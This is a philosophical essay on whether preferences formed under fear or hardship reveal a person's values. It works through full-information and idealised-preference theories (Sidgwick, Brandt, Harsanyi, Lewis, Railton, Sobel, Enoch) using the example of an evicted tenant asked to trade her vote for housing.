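Julia says the wish was sincere, but it doesn't follow that the wish showed what either of them had valued all along. Winston had already endured months of pain and terror without betraying her, so if extremity reveals values, the earlier torture revealed that he loved her. We would need a reason to think the rats revealed more, other than that they were worse. O'Brien suggests the opposite when he compares Winston to a falling man who clutches at a rope, and says that courage and cowardice are not involved. If almost anyone would have screamed the same thing, whomever they loved, the scream is poor evidence about Winston's love.

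The love does not come back after their release. This does not prove the bolder view, because O'Brien could have destroyed a love that was real until then.

In *Facing the Extreme* (1991), his study of the Nazi and Soviet camps, Tzvetan Todorov argued that moral life went on there, citing accounts of prisoners who shared their bread or looked after the sick. He was disagreeing with some survivors, who had written that hunger and terror destroyed morality and left only a struggle to stay alive. Todorov thought extreme situations could make ordinary virtues easier to see. But he also thought that beyond a certain degree of suffering, we learn from people's actions only how human beings react to unbearable pain, and nothing about them as individuals.

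There is a principled case for counting the kindness and excusing the rest, as Todorov does, although this can look inconsistent. An act is stronger evidence of what someone values when it is unusual under the pressure they face, which is also why a tenant's refusal under eviction was much more informative than her agreement. Nearly any starving person might steal bread, but few would give it away unless they cared a great deal about someone. The same reasoning applies to bad values, so a prisoner who used his last strength to torment an old rival would be showing a very deep hatred.

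### Whose idea of a true self

Most people don't seem to reason in this neutral way. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed the case of Pierpont, whose church had taught him to disapprove of his own homosexual desires. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes two opposed views of who he really is. According to the philosopher Joshua Knobe, members of the public tend to say that the desires reveal his real self, while most philosophers identify it with his commitments and values. Someone who thinks the rats revealed the real Winston takes the public's side and treats his commitments as a covering over his urges.

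Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that whether people attribute a change to someone's "true self" depends partly on whether they approve of it. In their first study, 130 people read about individuals who had changed for the better or for the worse, such as a neglectful father who became a loving one, or the reverse. Participants decided whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest, most essential part of him), a "surface self" picked up from other people, or neither. They mostly attributed improvements to the true self and deterioration to the surface self. In the second study, of 201 people, political liberals and conservatives were each more inclined to see the true self in changes that fitted their own values.

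Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same patterns. They report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, leaving other factors aside. On the choice between true and surface self, the effect of moral improvement fell from 0.39 in the original study to 0.20 in the repeat, while the political effect rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Lee and Feldman had changed the answer scale and the political categories, so the two values for the political effect aren't strictly comparable, but the result looks secure.

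These participants were reading short descriptions of strangers, none of whom was deciding anything under threat. Other findings are closer to the tenant's case. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* describes how people explained the behavior of an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is immoral but gives in to his attraction to men. Participants who were disgusted by male homosexuality were much more likely to blame a stressful event earlier that day, while those with positive attitudes toward it said he did it because he was gay. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report a similar pattern for strong emotion in *The True Self*. People assign less blame for a bad act if overwhelming emotion drove it, but they don't assign less praise for a good act driven by such emotion.

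So a listener who dislikes the idea of trading votes may blame the tenant's answer on fear, and one who has always thought voting pointless may say she is finally being sensible, though neither has learned much about her. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2015), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, note that even beliefs about what a person values seem to depend on the observer's moral opinion of what she does. The listener can guard against this by asking whether he would also have dismissed the change as panic if the eviction notice had turned a tenant who never voted into a passionate campaigner for tenants' rights.

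Strohminger and colleagues go further and call the true self a fiction, because its contents vary with the observer's values and people keep believing in a good true self whatever the evidence. Both are good reasons to stop looking for a hidden self that fear or calm might reveal. They are weaker objections to the idea of a considered value, which depends on what the tenant herself would endorse after reflecting, and an observer can be wrong about that. Occasionally there may be no single answer. In one of the 2014 studies, participants read about a man who approved of same-sex couples but felt repelled by them, and many thought both attitudes were part of his true self.

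### When liberty comes first

Everything so far assumes that if the tenant ranks things differently in fear and in calm, one of the rankings is probably mistaken. She might instead have a sound ranking that depends on her circumstances, as in an example from Rawls. In his theory of justice, the principle of equal liberty comes before the principle that governs economic inequality. The order is "lexical", like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first is the same. A society must satisfy the first principle before it turns to the second, so it may not give up basic liberties to make people richer.

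But Rawls claims only that this order is approximately right "at least in certain social circumstances". He explains elsewhere in the book that it applies once conditions are good enough for people to exercise their liberties effectively. Until then, a society may accept less than equal liberty, but only if it must do so to reach conditions in which everyone can enjoy the full set of equal liberties. Calm people could agree to this exception in advance, so it doesn't depend on panic. If the tenant would have said last year, in comfort, that anyone about to lose her home should put keeping it before having a vote, then her answer this winter reflects a priority she already had.

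But Rawls is discussing the basic institutions of a society, and one household's emergency doesn't make a country desperate. A very poor country that delayed its first elections until it had ended a famine might meet his condition, if it had no other way of reaching the point where everyone could vote. A rich city that offered tenants flats if they gave up their right to vote could not meet it, since the city could house them and still let them vote.

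## What a person would want if informed and calm

A listener who discounts what the tenant said in fear still has to work out what she values. On full-information accounts, he should ask about her idealised preference, meaning what she would want under specified better conditions. Loeb (1995) traces the lasting appeal of these accounts to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge. It is hard to believe that something is good for a person if she would be indifferent to it even when she understood it, or that whatever she wants is good for her when she has her facts wrong. An idealised preference seems to satisfy both intuitions because it is still her preference but no longer depends on her mistakes.

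The accounts disagree about which conditions are better. To see why this matters, suppose the tenant's judgment is wrong in two ways. She thinks her chance of staying housed without the bargain is 40 per cent, when it is really 80. Fear makes her vote seem almost worthless, so she rates a home without a vote at 90, though she would rate it at 70 if she were calm. As before, she rates a home with a vote at 100 and a vote without a home at 0.

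| Her condition | Keeping her vote | Taking the bargain | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened and misinformed | 40 | 90 | The bargain |
| Frightened but informed | 80 | 90 | The bargain |
| Calm but misinformed | 40 | 70 | The bargain |
| Calm and informed | 80 | 70 | Her vote |

Her answer would stay the same if someone only corrected her facts or only calmed her down. A friend who tried just one of these could easily conclude that she had meant what she said.

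### Imagining the consequences

Rosati (1995) finds the first clear statement of the idea in the work of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire. An obvious objection is that a man may want champagne while knowing that it will make him ill. Sidgwick explains that the man foresees the illness but does not "fore-feel" it, so the thought of it has too little effect on what he wants now. The tenant may likewise know about the election in May but feel nothing about missing it while the eviction notice lies on her table.

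Sidgwick identifies the desirable with what a person would desire if she judged it to be within her reach and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sensible people learn to stop longing for perfect health or great wealth, but they don't think these things any less good. On this definition, a secure home could still be good for a tenant who gave up hoping for one years ago and no longer feels much desire for it.

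Something desirable in itself can still have bad consequences, so Sidgwick also needs an account of what is good for a person on the whole. He considers judging a choice by whether she later regrets it, but rejects this test because some choices change what people want. A man might never regret sinking into "the life of a contented pig" because he no longer wants anything better. Likewise, if the tenant traded her vote and never missed it, her contentment would not prove that the bargain had been good for her. Sidgwick therefore defines a person's good on the whole as what she would want at the moment of choice if she accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, all the consequences of every course open to her.

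Sidgwick's test would correct the 40 per cent. It would probably lower the 90 too, since she would have to imagine each election she sat out. But she would also have to fully imagine being homeless, which might frighten her more than the notice does. Sidgwick sets no condition on her mood while she does this. He thinks that comparing experiences in this way normally produces a calm desire for one's good, but someone could do it correctly without becoming calm.

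Sidgwick called this definition admissible, but found it somewhat paradoxical to suppose that people have anything so elaborate in mind when they talk about their good. He thought it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason, which he believed requires equal concern for every moment of one's life. On this version, the tenant makes a mistake if she cares more about this month than about next year merely because it comes sooner, even if she has foreseen and imagined everything.

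### Repeating the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the idea into something more like a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive or arise from this process, and irrational if it would fade.

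Brandt applies the test to intrinsic desires, those a person would still have if she put all thought of consequences out of her mind. The tenant's wish to trade her vote for a home is not intrinsic, because the trade is only a means. We would have to separately test her aversion to homelessness and her attachment to voting, then see which was stronger. Every evening for a month, say, she might go over what happens to people who lose a home in her city, what the council has done about rents, and how her own ward voted.

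Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires the idealised person to know only established facts, while Sidgwick and Peter Railton require perfect or full information. If a judge has privately decided to let the tenant stay, Sidgwick's idealised tenant would know this but Brandt's would not. Brandt's standard is therefore easier to apply, though it allows the tenant to be wrong about something that would change her mind.

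Brandt also forbids some ways of changing a desire. The therapist may not use his prestige, praise or blame, rewards or punishments, or "artificially induced feeling-states like relaxation". Brandt wants only facts and logic to change desires, and he thinks each of these methods could introduce somebody's values. Oddly, this means a counsellor who taught the tenant breathing exercises before going over the facts would be breaking the rules, and the tenant's desires could pass the test while she was still terrified. In many cases the facts would calm her anyway, since an 80 per cent chance of staying is much less frightening than a 40 per cent chance. But many people know that flying is safe and are still afraid of it, and a tenant whose fear worked like that would still prefer the bargain.

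### Desires that early hardship has exaggerated

Brandt thought that hardship could distort desires for a lifetime. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, lists four kinds of desire that Brandt considered mistaken. Some rest on false beliefs, and some come from advertising or culture without any experience of the thing desired. Others generalise from an untypical case, as when someone bitten once dislikes all dogs. The fourth kind comes from severe early deprivation. Childhood poverty can leave an adult driven to accumulate wealth, and childhood powerlessness can leave her driven to accumulate power.

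Brandt relied on a theory of conditioning that explains how this could happen. For example, a child might go hungry and hear her parents fight whenever the family runs out of money. Through repeated association, she comes to feel distress at the mere thought of running short, and the distress then spreads to similar situations. At fifty, with a pension and savings, she feels it whenever her bank balance dips, and she wants money far more than anything she could buy with it would justify. Money is worth wanting, but the association has exaggerated how much she wants it.

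The remedy that matters most to Brandt is discrimination, which means reminding oneself of the differences between things one has learned to treat alike. Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk because, as a baby, he associated it with being cared for. He can remind himself that friends also offer comfort, and that milk is not the same as love. The woman of fifty can remind herself, whenever she feels the alarm, that she has savings and her parents had none. If the alarm weakens, part of her desire for money was irrational. The tenant cannot weaken her fear of losing her home this way if she is about to lose it, because her situation does not differ from the one she fears.

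Piper doubts that desires which began in deprivation would fade in this way. Someone who grew up poor and became rich might think about her childhood, feel proud of how far she had come, and so want wealth even more. Brandt accepts that no amount of reflection can remove some desires learned early, and he classes them as rational. Sennett finds this absurd, because an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and who keeps drinking in full knowledge of this, would then have a rational desire to drink.

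The result is especially awkward for desires that come from hardship. The more deeply an early deprivation affected someone, the less likely reflection is to change the resulting desire, and so the more likely the desire is to count as rational. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires on which the therapy has no effect. That seems right for the woman of fifty if her alarm never fades. We could then say that facts and logic don't count against her desire, without having to say that they support it.

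Brandt counted a desire as irrational only so far as repeated reflection would actually diminish it. He chose this test because almost every learned desire, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's own mother, depends on some accident of association. If a desire were irrational whenever reflection could conceivably weaken it, hardly any would be rational. Piper objects that Brandt's test is still a claim about a therapy that nobody has undergone, so the word "actually" adds nothing. The objection seems too strong, since what would happen differs from what could, and a person can try the therapy to find out.

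### The right state of mind

In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".

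Heathwood quotes Harsanyi's commitment to "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her. Harsanyi would say that he keeps to this principle even when he sets aside what she wants now, because her true preferences are also her own and she herself would disown a wish that came from a mistake or a panic. Whether a particular tenant would disown her wish is a factual question that an official cannot answer from the definition of true preferences alone.

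Under Harsanyi's conditions, the tenant is in the bottom row of the table and keeps her vote, but only because the court will probably let her stay. If her chance of staying really were 40 per cent, she would take the bargain even when calm.

Calm may not be the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Mild alarm could make a tenant read a notice carefully and get to court on time, while a very relaxed tenant might not open the envelope. Harsanyi defines the state by how well people choose in it, so anyone applying his definition needs an independent idea of what choosing well involves.

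Harsanyi's definition removes fear that interferes with the tenant's reasoning, but any fear she will live with afterwards is one of the relevant facts. If keeping her vote would leave her lying awake at night all winter, her idealised self should count that against keeping it, even though that self is calm.

David Gauthier's standard for considered preferences in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is much less demanding than the standard for considered values used here. He counts a preference as considered if what the person says she prefers agrees with what she chooses, and if the preference is stable under experience and reflection. He does not require her to be fully informed.

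Since nobody can offer the tenant the trade, we can't compare her words with a choice. The closest test might be whether she accepts a hostel place in another town when it is too late to register there for the May election. We can check whether her preference is stable by asking her again in a month, or after a night in the hostel. Talking to the housing adviser would also count as experience, and would probably change her mind. Without that conversation, she might go on preferring the trade for as long as the threat lasts, with nothing to correct her false belief.

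Under Gauthier's test, if people know their own circumstances well and have thought about them, no outsider can overrule their preferences by pointing to what they would want if they knew everything. But the test does little to detect the effects of long hardship, since the wishes of a woman who has lived with insecurity all her life may meet both conditions.

### Wanting to want

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposed that valuing a thing is desiring to desire it. An addict may strongly desire a drug but wish he didn't, in which case he does not value it. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under "the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance" with it.

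This proposal suits people in hot states because it doesn't treat a strong urge as a value in itself. The tenant may want the bargain badly and hate herself for wanting it. If she wishes she were the sort of person who would refuse, then by Lewis's definition she still values her vote. But fear can also shape her desires about her own desires. She might come to wish she had never cared about politics, since caring hasn't helped her keep her home. Relying on these higher-level desires therefore doesn't guarantee that the pressure has been excluded.

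Lewis then corrects her imagination by requiring her to picture vividly living in a safe home without a vote, and keeping the vote but losing the home. This may restore much of what fear has pushed out of her mind, but it will not tell her how likely either outcome is. A person can understand perfectly what homelessness is like and still be wrong about what the court will do. Lewis's account is therefore best suited to finding out how much she values each outcome, and she also needs ordinary information before she can choose between risks.

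Lewis was writing about values in general, relative to some group of people he called "us", and he allowed that other people might be disposed to value different things. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to all of humanity, as a target for a very powerful AI. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue against using human preferences as the target for AI, and part of their argument applies to this proposal. They say that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so agreement would not guarantee a good result. They also think that asking people what they would prefer if a belief turned out to be false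 is only a partial improvement, since it still makes accuracy depend on preferences. They would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the law. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that better-informed people would know which preferences had ruined societies in the past. Kazeev and Phan also appeal to idealised preferences themselves when they recommend their limits as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter".

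### Copying her or taking her advice

In 1995 the philosopher Michael Smith distinguished two ways a person's idealised self could guide her actual self. On the example model, the actual person should pursue what her idealised self would want for herself. On the adviser model, she should do what her idealised self would want her to do given her actual situation. In a case Smith borrowed from Gary Watson, a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. A calm version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry man walks over he will probably throw a punch, so a calm adviser would tell him to leave the court.

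The example model also fails for acquired tastes. Heathwood borrows a case from James Griffin, who said that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, though he might love it if someone trained his palate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer with little education whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self wants to spend the day on a hard problem, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

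Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids these results by using the adviser model. A person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's ends). Railton illustrates the account with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. In Zhuang's retelling in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), a fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, and would want his actual self to want clear liquids. If Lonnie drinks some water by chance and feels better, he may want water the next time he is ill, so his wants can move towards his good without anyone telling him what it is.

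Railton corrects facts, imagination and reasoning but leaves the actual person's situation as it is. He does not list mood separately, though his ban on errors of thought would rule out fear that led the adviser to misjudge the odds. The adviser's task is to say what the tenant should do about a real eviction, so the common objection that she would never want such a thing if she were safe and calm does not matter on this model. If her chance of avoiding eviction in court is 40 per cent, an adviser who cares deeply about voting can still tell her to take the home.

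The two models can give different answers even when the facts favour keeping the vote. Suppose the real chance is 80 per cent, but the tenant will be afraid all winter however often people tell her the odds, and this fear would take 15 points off the value of keeping her vote. A calm tenant choosing for herself would not face that fear, so she would compare 80 with 70 and keep her vote. An adviser would compare 65 with 70 and tell the frightened tenant to accept. The adviser does not share the fear or let it distort her judgment of voting, but she counts it because the tenant would have to live with it.

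The adviser model works only if the adviser wants the right things for the person she advises. Shemmer compares her with a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The man is thinking of his own convenience, so we would not conclude that cleaning the path is good for the neighbour. Similarly, a fully informed person might look down on her ignorant former self and want her to suffer. The natural solution, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the account circular. Heathwood and Shemmer both point out that being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and "good for someone" is the phrase the account is supposed to explain.

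Shemmer would instead restrict what the adviser may recommend. The advice must be reasonable, and it must be possible in principle to justify it to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. In Shemmer's example, a man's fully informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. The converted self wants him to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for him to do so given his actual point of view. Similarly, the tenant's idealised self might have read every work of political theory and become an anarchist who thinks voting is degrading. If the books did not require that conclusion, the tenant need not accept her advice about voting. Shemmer also argues that even this version of Railton's account fits poorly with what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

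Zhuang argues that it is hard to predict what the adviser would say. Suppose David is miserable in a foreign city and a music festival is on near his flat. His adviser would tell him to go if listening to music is good for him in itself. An outsider could guess whether it is from David's present tastes, but then the result depends on his current state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of David's opinions. The outsider could instead use the tastes David would have if fully informed, but these may mean nothing to him while he feels nothing for music. If the outsider cannot tell at all, Zhuang thinks, the account rests on personal desires that it does not explain. This last objection is the least convincing, since a concert could be good for David before anybody knew it was. But a housing officer has to choose between the first two methods. Relying on what a tenant wants this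 week lets her fear influence the result again, while she may not recognise what she would want if fully informed as her own preference.

Even if someone could be fully informed, which Rosati and David Sobel doubt, the answer also depends on how far the adviser's values may differ from the tenant's. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others let those values change. Under the stricter rule, the adviser can tell the tenant that the court will probably give her time, and remind her what voting has meant to her for twenty years. Under the looser rule, the adviser could also tell her to stop caring about voting, if full information would have led her to want that.

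## Objections to idealised preferences

A housing officer could treat the tenant's idealised preference as evidence, because he can learn something about what she already cares about from what she would say after a night's sleep and a talk with the housing adviser. Or he could agree with the full-information theorists that it defines her good, so that keeping her vote is good for her because her informed self would want it for her. The definition requires much more, since the informed self must be possible, at least in principle, and must reach a definite answer, and the tenant must have some reason to listen to her. Critics have attacked all of these assumptions, and most of their objections weaken the definition more than the use of idealised preferences as evidence.

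### The same facts in different words

Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change a person's desires. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects that a person can think about a fact only by representing it in some form, such as words, figures or pictures, and that how she represents it affects what she wants.

Brandt imagined a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles and advised him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman discusses the case because Brandt uses it to show that his definition of "good" can settle practical questions. But the professor's answer might depend on how the facts are presented. He could think of the drive to work as ninety minutes a day, or he could watch a film of the traffic. Both are accurate, and he might want the job after one and not after the other. Brandt's instruction to make the facts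 as vivid as possible doesn't settle which to use, since the film is more vivid but may show an unusually bad day.

The tenant's case is similar. The adviser could tell her that four in five tenants in her position keep their homes, or give her the same information by saying that one in five loses hers. With the first wording, she thinks of her chance of staying as 80 per cent, so keeping her vote is worth 80 to her. A home without a vote is worth 70, so she keeps her vote. If the second wording makes her act as though her chance were 65 per cent, keeping her vote is worth only 65, and she takes the bargain.

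A defender of Brandt can reply that the adviser should use both wordings, and several others, until her preference settles. This will often work, but it fails if her preference keeps changing with whatever she heard last, because no mixture of wordings is neutral. The question of what she would want if informed then has no definite answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who defines her good that way. The officer has still learned that she has no settled ranking of these two outcomes, and that he shouldn't rely much on her first answer.

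### Knowing what many lives are like

Velleman's objection would apply even to a single fact, while David Sobel and Don Loeb ask whether anyone could take in all the facts that full-information accounts require. To say which of the tenant's possible lives would be best for her, her informed self has to know what living each one would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considers ways she could learn this and finds a problem with each.

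The idealised agent might instead read complete and accurate descriptions of the other lives without living them. But some experiences teach people things that no description can. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can read about it for years without knowing whether she would like it, and hunger, love and religious faith are presumably harder to describe.

She might instead live the lives one after another, remembering each as she begins the next. This gives her first-hand knowledge, but her memories of earlier lives change how she experiences later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. A person who remembers many first kisses can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, one of the tenant's possible lives might be that of a woman who has never left her village and has no idea what she is missing. After ten lives in cities, the informed self can't experience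 that life as the woman would.

Amnesia is meant to stop knowledge of one life from changing the experience of another. The informed self lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. She then has to make sense of memories from people who cared about different things and judged their own lives by different standards. A nun and an actress, for example, may each think the other wasted her life. The informed self has to decide between them, and it isn't clear whose standards she should use. Sobel also doubts that a person could recover the memories of so many lives at once and stay sane.

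Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises more practical difficulties. Learning so much would take many lifetimes, and he doubts that anything recognisable as human psychology would allow it. Brandt avoids some of these difficulties by requiring only established facts, but Loeb thinks that restricting the facts to the science of a person's own day makes her good depend implausibly on when she lives. A painter who worked with lead before anybody knew it was poisonous was surely worse off for it, even though no fact established at the time would have deterred him.

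One reply is that the theory doesn't need a complete ranking. We call some people bald and others not without classifying everyone, and an account of a person's good could likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. The informed self could also compare lives two at a time, as people roughly do when they choose between careers. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they replace full information with enough information for the choice at hand, and someone then has to say how much is enough.

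The objection raises a problem for people in want or fear, because theorists usually require the adviser to be calm as well as informed. An adviser who is now safe and fed may not know what hunger or terror is like. If she has only read about eviction, she doesn't know it first-hand. If she went through it in the serial version, she remembered other lives in which she was safe, so it may have frightened her less than it frightens the tenant. Amnesia lets her go through the eviction believing that it is the only life she has. But when she regains her memory, the eviction may be so vivid that she is terrified again and no longer calm. If the memory is weak enough to leave her calm, she may have lost part of what she was supposed to know. Harsanyi's calm state of mind and Lewis's "fullest possible imaginative acquaintance" are therefore hard to satisfy together in the cases where hardship matters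 most.

The conflict may be less severe than it sounds. A woman who has given birth twice can decide about pain relief for a third birth while she is not in pain. She needs to remember how bad the pain was, which may not require feeling it again. How accurately people remember such pain is a question for experiments.

The objection is fairly mild for the tenant, because she has to compare two outcomes, has voted for years, and can talk to people who have lost their homes. It is more serious for a woman who has been insecure since birth. Her informed self would need to know what it is like to live securely for decades, and might then no longer understand how things look to the actual woman.

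### Whether the adviser's word counts

Even someone who could hold all this knowledge might be so unlike the tenant that the tenant has no reason to follow her advice. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices between very different paths, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and a life in business. A person who takes one of these paths comes to value things she would not have valued on the other, so an adviser who has learned what every path is like has been changed by all of them.

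Rosati's argument depends on her view, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If the informed self's wishes come from experiences that have deeply changed her, they may seem to the tenant like a stranger's. Shemmer worried about a hostile or careless adviser, but Rosati's adviser could be devoted to the tenant and still want things for her that she doesn't care about.

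Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so deal badly with the question of what kind of person to be. The tenant may admire people who vote whatever the consequences, and know that she isn't one of them. If her informed self starts from this week's motives, with more facts added, those motives might not include that ideal. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals can count among her motives, so the informed self would start with the tenant's admiration as well as her fear. This seems right, but it leaves open how much influence the ideal should have if it conflicts with the fear.

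Sarch (2010) rejects the claim that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this claim and finds that none succeeds. If he is right, the adviser's strangeness is no objection, because something could be good for the tenant even if she could never come to care about it. That may save a theory of welfare, but it doesn't help identify the tenant's considered values, because something she could never care about isn't one of her values, even if it would do her good.

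How much Rosati's objection matters depends on how different the idealised adviser is from the person she advises. A frightened tenant will still be the same woman, with the same friends and memories, once she has slept, spoken to the housing adviser and stopped shaking. With luck she will be in that state by June, so she has an obvious reason to take her calmer self's opinion seriously. She has a less obvious reason to listen to an adviser who has lived a thousand lives. The tenant can settle part of the question herself, while she is still frightened, by telling the officer whether she would want him to act on this week's answer or ask her again after the hearing.

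### Why ideal conditions should matter at all

David Enoch's objection would stand even if the informed self were possible and not at all strange. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that wanting makes things good should care about ideal conditions in the first place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have a reason to improve the conditions of a response if the response tracks something independent of it. A watch with a fresh battery is more likely to show the right time.
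2. If the response itself settled the facts, this reason would disappear. If it were noon whenever the watch read twelve, changing the battery would not make the watch any more accurate.
3. On full-information accounts, a person's informed wanting makes something good for her. It doesn't detect a goodness that was there already.
4. So these theorists cannot defend ideal conditions in the way we defend changing the battery.
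5. Nor do they have another good defence that fits their view.
6. So they have no principled reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones.

The fifth premise needs the most support. A theorist could say that idealised desires give better answers, since actual desires include wanting to drink from a poisoned glass. Enoch grants this for argument's sake, but replies that we could construct any number of theories to fit the answers we already believe. A theorist could also point out, as Lewis did, that people try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He makes an exception for theorists who admit that ordinary ideas about value are confused and offer a replacement. This is a large exception, since Brandt, Lewis and Railton all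 wrote in roughly that spirit.

Dropping ideal conditions altogether is also open to objection. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, considers a crude relativism on which something is wrong for a person whenever she disapproves of it. The post argues that reflection would then be superfluous, because nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken. Similarly, if whatever the tenant says this week is her value, the housing adviser can change her mind but cannot help her correct a mistake about what she values.

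In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the view that a person's desires determine their good, although he had previously attacked full-information accounts. He finds Enoch's diagnosis that theorists idealise to rig the answers odd, because critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want. A theorist with that aim would be unlikely to choose a method whose answers are so hard to work out.

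Sobel's main reply is that ideal conditions do help a person track independent facts, but these are facts about what an option would be like, not about its value. He compares these conditions to those of a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers vary the order of the flavours, have tasters rinse their mouths in between and make sure they are equally hungry for each one. The organisers can do this without any idea which flavour a taster will like best, or ought to, and her liking then settles which is best for her.

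Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing itself. His example is a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage to him but would get a miserable one. Sobel thinks that by giving authority to desires that fit what their objects are actually like, we follow through on the idea that wanting things makes them good, without bringing in an independent standard of value.

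Enoch also assumed that a desire-based theory of a person's good should start from her actual desires, because only these guarantee that she won't feel alienated from her own good. Sobel disagrees, arguing that butter pecan ice cream already suits someone who would love it but has never tried it, and that visitors to a town ask local people about restaurants without feeling that their tastes are threatened. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

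Sobel's reply seems to work for information, but it is less clear that it works for calm. A tenant who takes the bargain because she believes the 40 per cent figure is like the woman with the sweetheart. Suppose instead that she knows the right figure and still prefers the bargain because she is afraid. If fear has stopped her thinking about the elections she would miss, she has a false picture of life without a vote, and Sobel can say that her desire isn't really for that life. But she might picture it accurately and simply mind it less while frightened. Then she has made no factual mistake, and his rationale gives us no reason to prefer what she would want when calm.

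The ice cream tasting doesn't show why a preference expressed when calm should count for more. The organisers need everyone to be equally hungry for every flavour, but that doesn't tell them how hungry people should be. Someone who prefers chocolate when starving and lemon sorbet after lunch can answer accurately both times. A theorist who favours the calm answer needs another reason, perhaps that the tenant will be calm for most of the years in which she has to live without a vote.

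Enoch's argument also applies only to explanatory theories of welfare, which explain what makes something good for a person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes these from enumerative theories, which only list which things are good. An officer who asks the tenant again when she is rested doesn't need an explanatory theory. Her attachment to voting has shaped her life for years, whether or not anybody asks her about it, so he has an ordinary reason to ask again: she is likely to report it more accurately when rested.

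### Theories that keep her actual desires

Because appeals to a person's better-informed self raise so many problems, some philosophers abandon them. Murphy argues that a person's good consists in getting what she actually desires, and that the considerations that led others to require better information don't justify that requirement.

On such a theory, cherry pie is still bad overall for the man who doesn't know about his allergy, because the illness would frustrate his other desires. The tenant's figure of 40 per cent is a similar mistake. She actually wants to have a secure home and to vote, and the adviser's figure helps her see how she can do both.

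This works best if we count only intrinsic desires, the kind Brandt applied his test to. Sobel reports that Donald Hubin took that view. When someone is disappointed by getting what she thought she wanted, Hubin treats the disappointment as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. If the tenant got her home, lost her vote and felt cheated on election day, that would be some evidence about what she had wanted all along, although her wants might also have changed.

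Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, also rejects idealisation but gives a different account of which desires count. He doubts that only intrinsic desires do. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card may want them for what they will lead to, yet seeing them still seems good for him. Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so she wants to do anything she does voluntarily. In the other sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her, such as what she finds appealing or looks forward to. He argues that only desires in this second sense affect how well her life goes.

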